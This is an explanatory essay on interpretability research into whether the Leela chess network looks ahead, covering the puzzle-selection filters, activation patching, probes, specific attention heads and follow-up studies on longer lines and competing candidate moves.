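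The question for p.b. is whether the network does what chess players call calculation, which means carrying out moves in the mind and judging the resulting position. This takes people effort, but it lets them see things that their experience of similar positions would not have suggested. The blitz player who plays knight to g6 at a glance is not calculating. But that player has the rook move in mind and would not give up the knight without it, so Jenner's definition counts the glance as lookahead. In this example, the two writers could agree about everything that happens in the player's head and still disagree about what to call it.

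### The position after the move

Part of the exchange in *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* is also about terminology. Jenner sees a continuous spectrum between pattern recognition and general algorithms. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for exactly these squares. It could learn a slightly broader pattern, with the same mechanism also covering the mirror image, where the king is on a8 and b8 is under control. Or it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6 because capturing there would expose the king, which would also apply to other pieces landing on g6.

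Jenner treats exceptions the same way. A network trained on positions where a bishop on h6 blocks mate by a rook on h4 might still miss the same block against a rook on h3. Or it might generalize to every rook mate on the h-file, to rook mates anywhere, to mates by a bishop, or even to positions where the rook traps a queen instead of a king. Jenner doesn't think there is a particular point in this range where pattern recognition ends and lookahead begins, and he guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

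p.b. replied that the argument needs no sharp boundary, as long as some part of the spectrum is clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the experimental results. p.b. later added that everything on Jenner's list is pattern recognition, however broad it becomes.

Jenner's series runs from narrow mechanisms to broad ones, while p.b. asks a different question, whether the network assesses positions that have not yet arisen. A network could recognize blocks against every kind of rook mate without ever assessing a later position, and another could step through moves in its layers, but only when the enemy king is in a corner. In practice, breadth and the assessment of later positions probably go together, since a mechanism that works through moves should apply widely, but broad mechanisms alone do not settle p.b.'s question. This also limits what one can conclude from the similar mechanisms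 that *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports at different distances into the future.

Whether the network works out the position after a move is still an empirical question. In the position Leela receives, the pawn on h7 still stands between h4 and the king, and the network could handle this in either of two ways. A network that works out the later position would have to treat h7 as empty when it evaluates the rook's move. A recognizer could instead combine the geometry of rook moves, which is the same on every board, with a learned association that a pawn on h7 is no obstacle when the knight lands on g6.

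Both networks would represent h4, both would need to carry information from h4 to g6, and blocking what a rook attacks from h4 could harm both. They would differ in whether anything inside them corresponds to a board without the pawn on h7. They would also differ when an unfamiliar feature of the later position changes the result, which is why the tests p.b. proposed, and the one p.b. carried out, use unfamiliar material.

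Jenner and colleagues first thought of training probes to read future board positions from the network, but Jenner's post describes several obstacles. A linear probe, the simplest kind, can fail if the researchers describe the future board differently from how the network encodes it. It is also unclear which future board to look for, since the network might represent the most likely one, several with their probabilities, or the board that would result from a particular move. The probe they eventually published reads only the move, not the position it leads to.

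The evidence that the network represents future moves is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it represents future positions. The best evidence for future positions comes from the piece movement heads, which suggest that the network computes at least one feature of the later position, the effect of the piece from its new square. It is still unclear whether the network combines that feature with the other changes on the board.

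### Mostly patterns, with some lookahead

Jenner partly agrees with p.b. He agreed that Leela is probably not running a general algorithm in the broad sense that p.b. described. In an exchange after p.b.'s September post, he wrote that he expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He also found it quite plausible that lookahead contributes only a small part of Leela's playing strength, since the team had tested a narrow range of puzzles. In a comment on his own post, he pointed out that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

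According to p.b., it is also possible that the network relies mostly on patterns and occasionally benefits from lookahead, but deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of its success. The two positions are therefore close on how much lookahead matters overall, and differ more on whether the internal experiments are evidence for any lookahead.

The number of parameters that store patterns is a poor guide to whether the network looks ahead. By p.b.'s own definition, lookahead is built on top of move prediction and position evaluation, both of which can consist largely of learned patterns. The full Leela engine, for example, certainly searches, even though its tree search is a comparatively short program and nearly all its chess knowledge is in the network. A network that had learned some form of lookahead could likewise use most of its parameters to store patterns.

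The remaining disagreement was over whether the spectrum has a turning point. p.b. argues that it must, because a recognizer improves by storing more knowledge, while a search algorithm needs comparatively little. A network moving from one to the other should therefore start to discard what it has stored at some stage. Something like this happens in grokking, where a small network trained on a toy task first memorizes its examples and only much later learns the general rule. p.b. thinks this does not happen in Leela.

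Jenner would probably also put Leela below the point where storage peaks, if there is one. But his spectrum runs from a table that lists the answer for every position to a brute-force tree search with no heuristics. Any step away from the table already reduces the amount stored, so he doesn't see where storage would have to peak. Leela is far from both ends, and he finds it hard to place it more exactly. He therefore avoids claims about how much of its play is pattern recognition and how much is reasoning, and argues only that the network has a particular internal structure.

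Both could be right, because p.b. describes what should happen over the course of training, while Jenner describes a range of possible algorithms and does not expect training to move the network along it. p.b.'s version has the advantage that researchers could check it by comparing copies of the network saved at different stages of training, but neither cited such a comparison for Leela.

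## How the choice of puzzles limits the result

Jenner and colleagues avoid claims about how much of Leela's play depends on lookahead, in large part because of the puzzles they chose. They built a filter to find positions where the network was "especially likely to use look-ahead", rather than sampling ordinary chess positions. The lookahead they found could be real and still be rare in other positions.

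### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The starting set was 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one move that keeps the advantage. In an opening or a slow middlegame, several moves often have about the same value and no line wins by force, so Lichess's own selection removes nearly all quiet play. The minimum of three plies also excludes tactics that win immediately.

The puzzles then had to meet three conditions on the probabilities that the networks give to moves. In the knight sacrifice example, the weak network, Little Demon 2, must give at most 10% to knight to g6, and at most 10% to rook to h4 when it receives the position after the pawn captures the knight. Leela must give each of those two moves at least 50%. Finally, the weak network must give at least 50% to the opponent's pawn capture. About 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles (2.5%) pass. Most of the others fail because the weak network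 can solve them.

Jenner and colleagues gave these thresholds in June 2024 and kept them in the NeurIPS version. Cruz reused their puzzles but describes the same filter differently in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*. In Cruz's description, the weak network must give the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%, with no limit on the player's later moves. Leela's threshold is 50% in both accounts.

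The two descriptions can't both be true of the same set of puzzles. The released puzzles may well follow Cruz's version, since Cruz worked from the code that Jenner and colleagues released, and Jenner gave the 5% figure in his exchange with p.b. about the September post. The running example also fits Cruz's version better. Once the pawn has left the h-column, rook to h4 is checkmate in one, and even a weak chess network would probably give that move a probability above 10%. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to rebuild the set from the paper, but it matters less here because both versions favor the same kinds of puzzle.

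The limit on the weak network removes easy tactics. Jenner argues that Leela might play a natural-looking move without registering why it works, so finding such a move is poor evidence of lookahead. If the weak network gives the move almost no chance, Leela's choice is better evidence that it has picked up the tactic. The team preferred this measure of what is hard for neural networks to Lichess's difficulty ratings, which are based on human attempts. Without the easy tactics, their experiments cannot show how much of Leela's everyday tactical play involves lookahead. The limit also does not rule out pattern completion, since Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weak network in which to store finer patterns.

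The threshold for Leela removes the puzzles it gets wrong. The experiments look for a known future move, and when Leela fails, it might be representing any of many wrong lines. In June 2024 the researchers wrote that they had no reason to expect a network that fails to find the best line to represent it. In the NeurIPS version they added that Leela may fail precisely because it represents an incorrect continuation. But if Leela solves these puzzles by looking ahead, the signs of lookahead should be weaker in puzzles it gets wrong, or should point to a different move. Nobody can check this on the filtered set because it contains no failures, though Sandmann and colleagues later studied puzzles that the network gets wrong.

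Leela receives the position after the pawn's capture as a separate input, so a high probability for the third move, rook to h4, shows only that Leela would play it from that position. The experiments have to establish whether Leela already represented the move two plies earlier.

The condition on the opponent's reply removes puzzles where the opponent has more than one plausible reply. Jenner told Filan that in such puzzles the team would not know which third move to look for. The results therefore don't extend to positions where the network would have to prepare for several replies at once.

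Selecting puzzles with near-forced replies also makes lookahead and pattern completion harder to tell apart. Pattern completion works best on these puzzles because a stored sequence is most reliable when the opponent always answers in the same way. The winning move is hard to spot, but there is only one line to follow. Whether a reply counts as "near-forced" depends on the weak network's probabilities. In the knight sacrifice, the capture is Black's only legal move, but a puzzle also passes the published threshold if the weak network gives the recorded reply 55% and another reply 45%.

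Puzzles with longer solutions are much rarer. To build a set of seven-ply puzzles, Cruz raised the limit on the probability the weak network could give the correct first move to 20% and dropped the condition on the reply. This yielded only about 2,200 puzzles from a database of four million. Most solutions in the original set end after the third move, so the experiment on the piece movement heads, which needed longer lines, covers only a minority of the 2.5% of puzzles selected for that set.

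### The selection of altered positions

The size of the effect in activation patching also depends on which altered position the researchers use. According to Jenner's post, they first patched in vectors from random positions in their dataset, but this made so many parts of the network seem important that the results did little to show which ones mattered. Small changes made to a position by hand worked much better if they spoiled the best move for a reason that was not obvious. The team used the weak network to automate the search for such changes.

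Besides bringing Leela's probability for the correct move below 10%, an alteration may lower the weak network's log odds for that move by at most 0.2, which would take a move from 10% to about 8%. Leela's estimated probability of a win minus that of a loss can rise by no more than 0.1. Jenner and colleagues call the exact cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. From the alterations that remain, they take the one with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weak network's move probabilities before the change, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

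$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m P(m)\log\frac{P(m)}{M(m)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m Q(m)\log\frac{Q(m)}{M(m)}.$$

The sums run over moves $m$, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it grows as they differ more.

If $E_s(x,a)$ is the log-odds reduction from patching square $s$ in puzzle $x$ with vectors from the altered position $a$, the published averages have the form

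$$\bar{E}_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_s(x_i, a_i^*),$$

where $N$ is the number of puzzles and $a_i^*$ is the single alteration selected for puzzle $x_i$. They are averages over chosen contrasts. With another rule for choosing $a_i^*$, the same network and the same puzzles would give different numbers.

Part of the size of these effects follows from how the puzzles were selected. Leela gives the correct move a probability of at least 50% in the puzzle, so its log odds are at least 0. In the altered position they are below $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. Replacing all 64 vectors at some layer with those from the altered position would make the remaining layers compute exactly what they compute for that position. This would lower the log odds by at least 2.2 in every puzzle, whatever algorithm the network uses. The average of 1.88 for the third move's target square is therefore notable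 less for its size than because it comes from a single square, while the most important of the 61 other squares averages 0.55.

The selection also affects where the effect appears, though less strongly. An alteration that hardly changes the weak network's probability for knight to g6 is unlikely to be as obvious as a pawn guarding g6. It will often spoil a later move instead, as the pawn on h6 does, which makes a large effect on that later move's square less surprising. Jenner and colleagues do not sort their alterations by which move they spoil. The ablations and the probe avoid this problem, but they still use the filtered puzzles.

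### A set made up mostly of sacrifices

The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. Given the sizes of the two sets, this implies that the filter keeps about 4.4% of the puzzles with this feature and 0.8% of the others.

Jenner and colleagues attribute the difference to sacrifices. A sacrifice loses material at first, so a small network would plausibly tend to miss it. But the shared square is only a rough sign of a sacrifice, because an even trade also has a capture and a recapture on the same square, and a player can sacrifice a piece by leaving it under attack while moving another.

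The researchers divided the puzzles by whether the first two target squares coincide, and every experiment gave noticeably different results for the two groups. The effects were generally much stronger when the squares coincide. The overall pattern was still similar in most experiments, so the results do not depend entirely on sacrifices.

L12H12 is the exception. Where the first two squares differ, zeroing its main connection, from the third move's target square to the first's, does less harm than zeroing its other 4,095 weights together. That alone is not strange, given how many weights are zeroed, but zeroing them also does more harm in these puzzles than in the full set, whereas every other ablation does less. Jenner and colleagues think any other function the head has here is probably less important, because patching its whole output has a much smaller effect. Judging by the scales of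 their plots, the largest average effect of patching any single head is below 0.2 where the squares differ and above 0.4 where they coincide.

The reversal also weakens the check on whether L12H12 carries information to the first move's square or the second's. The researchers ran it on the puzzles where the two squares differ, but neither connection has much effect in those puzzles. The check is therefore weak evidence about what the head does in sacrifices, where the head matters most.

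Cruz divided the puzzles more finely, by which of the first three moves' target squares coincide. This analysis used the same puzzles and the same retrained network, so it is not an independent replication. It shows that the puzzles with different first and second target squares do not all behave alike. Patching the third move's target square has the least effect when the third move captures the piece that made the second move, and somewhat more when all three squares differ. Patching any single head does not have a strong effect in either case.

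The effect is largest when the first two moves share a square and the third lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. Patching L12H12 in these puzzles lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest drop for any head in any three-ply group. When all three moves land on one square, two other heads, L11H10 and L11H13, respond more strongly. Cruz also found that L12H12's connection matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, even when the squares are arranged the same way. The running example, a sacrifice that gives checkmate on the third move, is therefore the kind of puzzle in which the head's role is clearest.

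### Adjusting the average for the mix

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the extra sacrifices could raise the headline average. Let $a$ be the average effect of patching the third move's target square at layer 10 where the first two squares coincide, and $b$ the average where they differ. In the filtered set,

$$0.83a + 0.17b = 1.88.$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $b$ is 1.0. Then $a$ is about 2.06. With the two kinds of puzzle in their original proportions, the average would be

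$$0.47 \times 2.06 + 0.53 \times 1.0 \approx 1.5.$$

Even if $b$ were zero, the reweighted average would be about 1.1. So the surplus of sacrifices could inflate the average considerably but could not account for all of it.

The result for L12H12 is more sensitive to the mix of puzzles. Zeroing its main connection lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in just over a tenth of the filtered puzzles. If the first two squares coincided in all of those puzzles, they would make up about 12% of the puzzles with coinciding squares, but only about 6% of all puzzles in the original mix. This is again an illustration, and the true share depends on how many affected puzzles have different first and second squares.

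Both calculations change only the proportions of the two groups, so they leave out most of the selection. They assume that a sacrifice the weak network finds would show the same effect as one it misses. That is doubtful, since the researchers removed easy puzzles because they expected them to need less lookahead. The calculations also assume that the effect would be the same in puzzles that Leela fails or where the opponent has several plausible replies.

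The same method could not measure the effect for many of the discarded puzzles. If the weak network solves a puzzle, an alteration that spoils the solution will often also lower that network's probability for the correct move, and the rules then reject the alteration. The figure of 1.5 is therefore not an estimate for the 900,000 puzzles, where the average would probably be lower. Matching the original mix also brings the average no closer to ordinary chess positions, because that mix consists of Lichess puzzles too.

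### Whether the selection makes the result circular

Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that were likely to involve lookahead and then reported finding lookahead in them. This isn't circular, because they filtered the puzzles using only the two networks' outputs, not the effect of patching the third move's square. A puzzle can pass the filter even if Leela stores nothing on h4 and L12H12 doesn't connect h4 with g6. The largest patching effects could instead be on, say, the black king's square. Some of the puzzles that pass show no effect at all, so passing the filter doesn't guarantee the result.

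A hand-picked position is as good as a random one for showing that Leela looks ahead in some positions, provided that the evidence within it holds up. Researchers need to know how their sample relates to the rest only if they want to show that Leela looks ahead in a given share of positions. Jenner and colleagues mostly make the first kind of claim, and they limit their findings to "certain board states."

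"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" concludes that lookahead plays an important role in "many tactically complex states". Its 22,500 puzzles support "many" as a count but not as a share of tactical positions, because the filter discards 97.5% of a collection that is tactical to begin with.

This defense justifies the choice of puzzles but not the interpretation of what the network does on them. If a refined pattern would produce the same measurements, as p.b. argues, a larger or more representative set of puzzles would not make those measurements evidence of calculation. The existence claim holds only for the weak sense of lookahead, and only as far as the experiments establish it for the puzzles they cover.

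Jenner and colleagues also say they set the filter's thresholds after looking at a few puzzles by hand, aiming for ones that seemed interesting, and did not tune the procedure on interpretability results. According to Jenner's post, the team first worked with ordinary tactics puzzles and got a few promising but weak results. They then discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve, which made the results "instantly cleaner". The two accounts are compatible if the researchers never adjusted the thresholds in response to results, but they had seen results before they settled on this kind of filter.

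The average effect of 1.88 over 22,500 puzzles comes from a favorable set and is probably not typical, although one sensible filtering decision could not have produced it by chance. The margin of ±0.04 covers only the chance variation among puzzles that pass the filter. Jenner and colleagues warn that unknown systematic errors might be much larger than the statistical ones.

A skeptic who used the same filter would also face objections. p.b. considered using a weaker network to choose puzzles for the September test, but saw that critics could object that the test used only puzzles that such networks are bad at. Measuring how many hard puzzles Leela solves can make it look weak, while keeping only the ones it solves can make lookahead seem common.

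### Puzzles outside the filter

Jenner writes in his post that the team first tried ordinary tactics puzzles, where the results were "very noisy" and the effects often small. He thinks many of those puzzles were easy enough to solve by matching patterns. Small average effects can arise in several ways, so they don't show that Leela does not look ahead in these puzzles.

The average may combine large effects in some puzzles with no effect in others. If patching had an effect of 1.88 in a fifth of the puzzles and none in the rest, the average would be only about 0.4, even though the network depended heavily on the future move's square in that fifth. (These proportions are invented.) Jenner's description fits this, because he writes that effects the team had seen in some fraction of the puzzles appeared more reliably after the filtering.

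Leela may also look ahead in easy puzzles without needing to, as Jenner suggested to Filan. Alternatively, the researchers may be patching the wrong square when the opponent has several good replies. Leela may then represent a different third move from the one in the recorded solution, so patching the square from the recorded solution would miss the relevant information.

Small effects also don't show that the network is using weaker lookahead. A square can matter a little for reasons unrelated to lookahead, and Jenner's post gives no figures for other squares in the unfiltered puzzles, so we can't tell whether the third move's square mattered more than the others. Jenner also says the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions, but he describes this evidence as anecdotal.

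Researchers could learn more by relaxing one condition at a time. They could still require near-forced replies and puzzles that Leela solves, but include puzzles of every difficulty and sort them by the probability the weak network gives to the correct move. They could then zero L12H12's main connection, or the connections in the piece movement heads, on all of these puzzles, because zeroing needs no altered positions. If zeroing did steadily less harm as the puzzles became easier, Leela's choice of move would depend on these connections mainly in hard tactics.

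That would still leave open whether the network represents the third move in easy puzzles without using it. Running the probe on the same puzzles would help answer this. If the probe could still find the third move where the ablations did no harm, the vectors would contain information about the move even though the output did not depend on the ablated connections.

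## How many moves ahead, and along how many lines

Most of the evidence so far concerns the third move, and a practiced player can often see that far without calculating. Longer lines are a harder test. In the comments on Jenner's post, p.b. argued that very deep combinations can be found by calculation if the moves are forcing enough, but not by pattern recognition, because the possibilities multiply so fast that nearly every deep combination is new.

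With about 30 legal moves at each ply, a position has about 27,000 lines of three plies, 24 million of five and 22 billion of seven. Longer lines can also fail in more ways. A network that recognizes the knight sacrifice has to learn a few exceptions, such as when the bishop can drop back to h6. If the mate took two more moves by each side, the network would have to learn exceptions for those moves too, and each combination would appear less often in its training.

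Near-forced replies remove most of this branching from the puzzles. If the opponent never had a choice and the player had 30 moves each turn, there would be 30 × 30 = 900 lines of three plies and 810,000 of seven. A network that favored the right move in every position would then need to follow only one line. So the puzzles can test how far ahead Leela follows a line, but they hardly test whether it can handle many lines.

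A network might also find a long line by joining short patterns, such as a sacrifice that opens a file and a familiar mate along that file. This would be pattern completion if the network had learned the whole sequence from similar positions, but close to what p.b. calls lookahead if it could join the two parts without having seen them together in training. Finding information about a late move inside the network is not enough to distinguish these cases.

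The architecture also limits how far ahead Leela can look, because the network has the same fifteen layers for a long line as for a short one. Another commenter on the post cited *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024), in which a similar network seemed to stop improving at about eight layers. The commenter took this as a sign that such networks have trouble learning deeper lookahead.

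### The fifth and seventh moves

The main study of longer lines is Cruz's *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It takes its three- and five-ply lines from the filtered puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, and its seven-ply lines from Cruz's own set of about 2,200 puzzles.

Cruz concludes that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead". These moves are plies, and the count includes the move the network is choosing, so the seventh is the solver's fourth move and comes six plies after the current one. Chess players would call the whole line a four-move combination.

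To sort the puzzles, Cruz labels each line by the squares on which its moves land. The first target square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice is 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook then lands on h4. A line whose first three moves land on three different squares is 123. A five-ply line would be 11223 if White gave up a bishop on h7, the king took it, White gave up the other bishop on g7, the king took that too, and White's queen gave check from g4.

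Cruz patched the target squares for every pattern with at least 50 puzzles. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most of the five-ply patterns, strongest in 11223 and barely visible in 11233. Patching the seventh move's square had a small but nonzero effect in most patterns, and Cruz suggests that this is about as far as the network can look. As with the second move, patching the fourth move's square had no significant direct effect.

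The probe results were similar. In the pattern 1123456, accuracy fell with each move further ahead. By the seventh move, the probe was only slightly more accurate than one trained on a network with random weights.

Several features of the experiment could make late moves look less important than they are. One is that the seven-ply set has only about 2,200 puzzles across all its patterns, while a probe of the kind Jenner and colleagues used has tens of thousands of learned parameters. The comparison with a random-weight network is fair because it has the same shortage of data, but a probe trained on more puzzles might do better.

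The recorded line may also be the wrong one to look for, because in some puzzles Leela may expect a different fifth or seventh move. The seven-ply set includes only puzzles where Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but Cruz lists no such condition for the later ones.

Long lines pose another difficulty for patching, because in a seven-ply puzzle an alteration can spoil the solution at any of the solver's four moves. If it stops the third move from working, there is little reason to expect the vector on the seventh move's square to change. The average effect for the seventh move would then be small even if the network relied on it heavily. Researchers could check this by sorting the alterations by which move they spoil.

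The evidence for the fifth move is good, since patching and probing give consistent results and the effect is clear in several patterns. The evidence for the seventh move is too weak to establish much on its own.

In the pattern 12345, where every move lands on a new square, the probe predicted the opponent's fourth move less accurately than the solver's fifth. This doesn't fit a simple picture of calculation, because someone who plays through a line in order has to settle the fourth move before choosing the fifth to answer it. The network might instead work backward from a winning idea, or it might store a whole pattern in which the solver's moves matter more than the replies. The opponent may also often have two replies that the same fifth move answers.

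### The same order at later plies

How much a future move matters depends on where the two moves before it landed. Cruz writes the landing squares of three successive plies as three letters, using different letters for different squares. The last letter represents the square of the future move, which is the square Cruz patches.

| Pattern | What happens | Three-ply label | Five-ply example | Effect of patching the last move's square |
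|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent replies on the square of the solver's move, and the solver then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strongest |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | In between |
| ACC | The solver captures the piece that has just replied | 122 | 11233 | Weakest |

The order is the same for the third move and for the fifth, where Cruz compares three families of puzzles. Three patterns can be ordered in six ways, so a family would match by chance about one time in six. The seventh move fits this order less well. ACC is still the weakest, but AAC and ABC are about equal, and even this holds only when comparing puzzles whose first four moves have the same labels.

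The head L12H12 follows roughly the same rule. In the pattern 11223, it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first's, and also to the third's. The first three plies and the last three both have the form AAC here, and the last three tend to take precedence. In three of the seven-ply patterns, the head also plays a small role in carrying information from the seventh move's square to the first's.

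There are exceptions. In 12334 the last three plies have the form AAC, so the head should mainly carry information from the fifth move, but it carries information from the third move to the first. In 12344 the head should do some of that but does not, and Cruz writes that it seems to be doing something else entirely. The order for the third move also does not hold among 11223, 12334 and 12223, where patching the third move's square has about the same effect. All three patterns end in AAC, so the fifth move may be taking over some of the third move's importance.

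Cruz drew the rule from these same results, so its fit with them is not an independent test. But Cruz reported every pattern with enough puzzles, including those that break the rule.

The order may also have more to do with chess than with Leela. In an AAC line, the solver has often just given up a piece, and if the next move fails, the sacrifice is a blunder. In an ACC line, the solver captures a piece that has just moved, and if that fails, the solver may lose only the expected gain. A future move would then matter more in AAC lines at any depth, and any network that played these positions well could show the same order. Cruz's comparison doesn't distinguish this explanation from a mechanism the network reuses.

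### Different heads for different lines

Other heads fit poorly with the idea of a single mechanism that treats every step alike. L12H17, for example, carries information from the third move's square to the first's in some five-ply puzzles, such as those in which the fifth move returns to the first move's square (11231). In those puzzles, the network relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12, but patching L12H17 has no significant effect in three-ply puzzles.

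A third head, L13H3, does a weaker version of the job in 11223 and 11233. It is one layer after L12H12, so the two could form a relay. In 11223, L12H12 could move information from the fifth move's square to the third's, and L13H3 could then move it to the first's. That would be more like working back through a line than a single jump is. But Cruz did not test whether L13H3 depends on what L12H12 delivers.

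The importance of each head also depends on whether the line ends in checkmate. L12H12 matters more in mating lines, including those in five-ply puzzles, while L12H17 matters more in non-mating lines. Cruz concludes that the network may use distinct mechanisms for the two kinds of line.

If the network used a general procedure for following moves, there would be no obvious reason for this division, because moves work the same way until the line ends. A collection of learned patterns could easily produce it, since mating attacks look different from tactics that win material. But the division could also come from how the network evaluates the end of the line, because checkmate settles the game, while a line that wins a knight still requires evaluating whether the extra knight is enough to win.

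L12H12 also attends to the squares of a recorded mating line when Leela ranks another move higher. Jenner's definition of lookahead concerns moves the network is likely to make, but here the network is going to reject the line. This could mean that Leela considers lines before discarding them, but it could equally mean that the head responds to a mating pattern whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

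### A reusable procedure or reusable templates

Jenner could cite the fifth-move results as evidence of general mechanisms, since one head plays a similar role for the third move in one puzzle and the fifth in another. Cruz similarly argues that the network seems to have learned mechanisms not tied to a particular ply.

p.b. could cite the same results. The mechanisms depend on whether moves share a square and on whether the line ends in mate, which is how templates would behave. A template for "give up a piece here, then strike there" could apply at the first move or the third without anything in the network working out the position in between. Cruz's own phrase for what the network has learned is "general pattern-matching mechanisms".

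Of the two findings, the reuse across plies is more informative about how Leela works. It makes the narrowest form of the pattern account, in which each combination has its own stored answer, unlikely. The dependence on squares makes a uniform step-by-step procedure unlikely too. That leaves a middle range, in which the network applies fairly general templates at several points along a line, roughly as Jenner had guessed.

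It is still unclear whether that range should be called planning. Cruz concedes that the study "cannot definitively determine whether the observed behavior represents true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

### Two lines in one position

Search requires comparing lines, so a network that followed one line to the fifth move would still not be searching. A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that a network should be able to examine several lines in parallel during a single pass, since it computes so much at once, and proposed looking for this.

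Cruz tested for lookahead along two lines in positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela had to give one opponent reply a probability of at least 70%, and then do the same for its own next move. One of the two lines had to be the recorded solution. Cruz excluded checkmates, and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares so that patching a square would affect only one line.

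Of about four million puzzles, 609 (roughly one in 6,700) met all the conditions. The plots cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, together fewer than half of the 609. Even after this selection, between half and two thirds of the puzzles had a noticeable gap between the probabilities of the two first moves.

When Leela slightly preferred one line (A) to another (B), patching the target square of B's first move consistently made the network more likely to choose A. Patching the target square of B's third move often did too. Patching the corresponding squares in A had the same effect in favor of B. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers the longer-term consequences of alternative moves.

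The first of these effects is close to automatic. Leela computes the score of B's first move partly from the vector on its target square, so damaging that vector should lower B's probability, and other probabilities must then rise. The effect from the square of B's third move is more informative, because nothing in the architecture ties that square to B's first move.

How much more depends on the policy network's last step. It gives each move $m$ a raw score $z_m$ and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so the log odds of A are

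$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = z_A - \log\sum_{m\neq A} e^{z_m}.$$

If A and B are the only serious candidates, the log odds of A are approximately $z_A - z_B$, the difference between their scores. Suppose their scores start equal, and patching the square of B's third move lowers B's score by 1. The log odds of A rise from 0 to 1, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%, even though A's score has not changed.

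The experiment shows that B's score depends on the square of B's own third move. This is evidence of lookahead, in Jenner's weak sense, along a second line in the same position. The 2024 experiments did not provide such evidence. But a network that had matched two patterns separately would also produce this result, because the softmax compares all legal moves regardless of how the network computed their scores.

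The softmax is also consistent with search, since a search program can score each line separately and then take the best. To support search, the experiment would have to show that the scores come from evaluating where the lines lead. Researchers could also compare A's score with that of a third, unrelated move. If patching B's line raised A's score relative to that move as well, information about B would be reaching A before the final step.

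The choice of puzzles also limits the result. Cruz describes the two first moves as about equally good, but a Lichess puzzle has only one winning first move, so one of the two lines loses the advantage even though Leela gives its first move a probability of at least 30%. If the network compares the two lines, the comparison has not settled which is better, although each line is only three plies long and Leela predicts both continuations confidently. These positions can't show how often comparison succeeds, because Cruz chose ones where the network does not clearly favor one move.

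### Separate computations for candidate moves

L12H12 seems to treat the two lines separately. When Cruz zeroed its connections in these puzzles, the ones that mattered ran from a line's third move to the same line's first move. Connections between lines A and B had no significant effect.

A different method gave similar results in BT4, a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained replacement modules that break each layer's work into many small parts called features. For example, one feature is active on squares where the opponent has a knight, and another on squares the player's bishop can reach. They switched off one feature at a time to find the 100 that most affect the probability of a given move.

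They then compared the sets for the network's two most likely moves by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The overlap averaged 7.05%, which means the two moves share about 13 of their 100 features. Randomly chosen sets would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.63% when the network was confident and 8.39% when the top two moves were close.

Features for the same move influenced each other much more than they influenced features for the rival move. In confident positions, the average effect was 67.1% between features for the same move and 1.8% between features for rival moves. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning across candidate moves.

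The separation is weak evidence of search, because BT4 computes each move's score from the two squares the move connects. Lin and colleagues note that their results fit this design. Two moves with different squares would have largely separate features even if the network evaluated both without looking ahead. The overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start from the same square, as one would expect if much of the overlap comes from the squares themselves. None of these percentages measures how many of the features concern later plies.

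Their individual examples, such as the knight sacrifice on g6, bear more directly on lookahead. In BT4, features for a rook attack on h4 contribute to the choice of the knight move, and later features pass this information to g6. This is a single position, and the researchers had to interpret the features themselves, but it extends the third-move result to another network with a different method.

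Another example shows that the parallel computations may do little to settle which move is best. White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it assigns to a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. A procedure that played out each candidate move and checked the result would find the mate with or without that pawn.

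This failure is unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of Lichess mate-in-one puzzles, though its accuracy falls as the mates get longer. The network's training rewards winning rather than winning quickly, so by that standard this may not be much of a failure. If the pawn capture also wins, training does little to favor the mate over it, but without the pawn on g2 White's king may be too exposed for anything slower.

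### Two routes to checkmate

A cleaner test of comparison would use positions in which both lines really win. Cruz searched the Lichess puzzles for sacrifices of the 112 type in which two different first moves lead to mate in two. The search found none, as expected of puzzles with a single solution, so Cruz composed a few by hand.

In the first of these, Leela chose neither mate, though L12H12 still attended weakly to the right squares. Cruz then changed the position to discourage the rook moves Leela had preferred. The network now favored the two mates, and the head attended to their squares much more strongly. It also connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. Such cross-connections might help the network compare the lines. Or the head might link any promising first move to any mating square, regardless of which line each belongs to. A handful of composed positions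 is too few to tell which explanation is right.

The informal test with two mating routes that Jenner described to Filan measured the network's evaluation rather than its choice of move. This avoids the problem that lowering the probability of one move automatically raises the probability of others. Either route was enough to keep the evaluation high, which Jenner compared to a logical "or", or to taking the maximum of two values.

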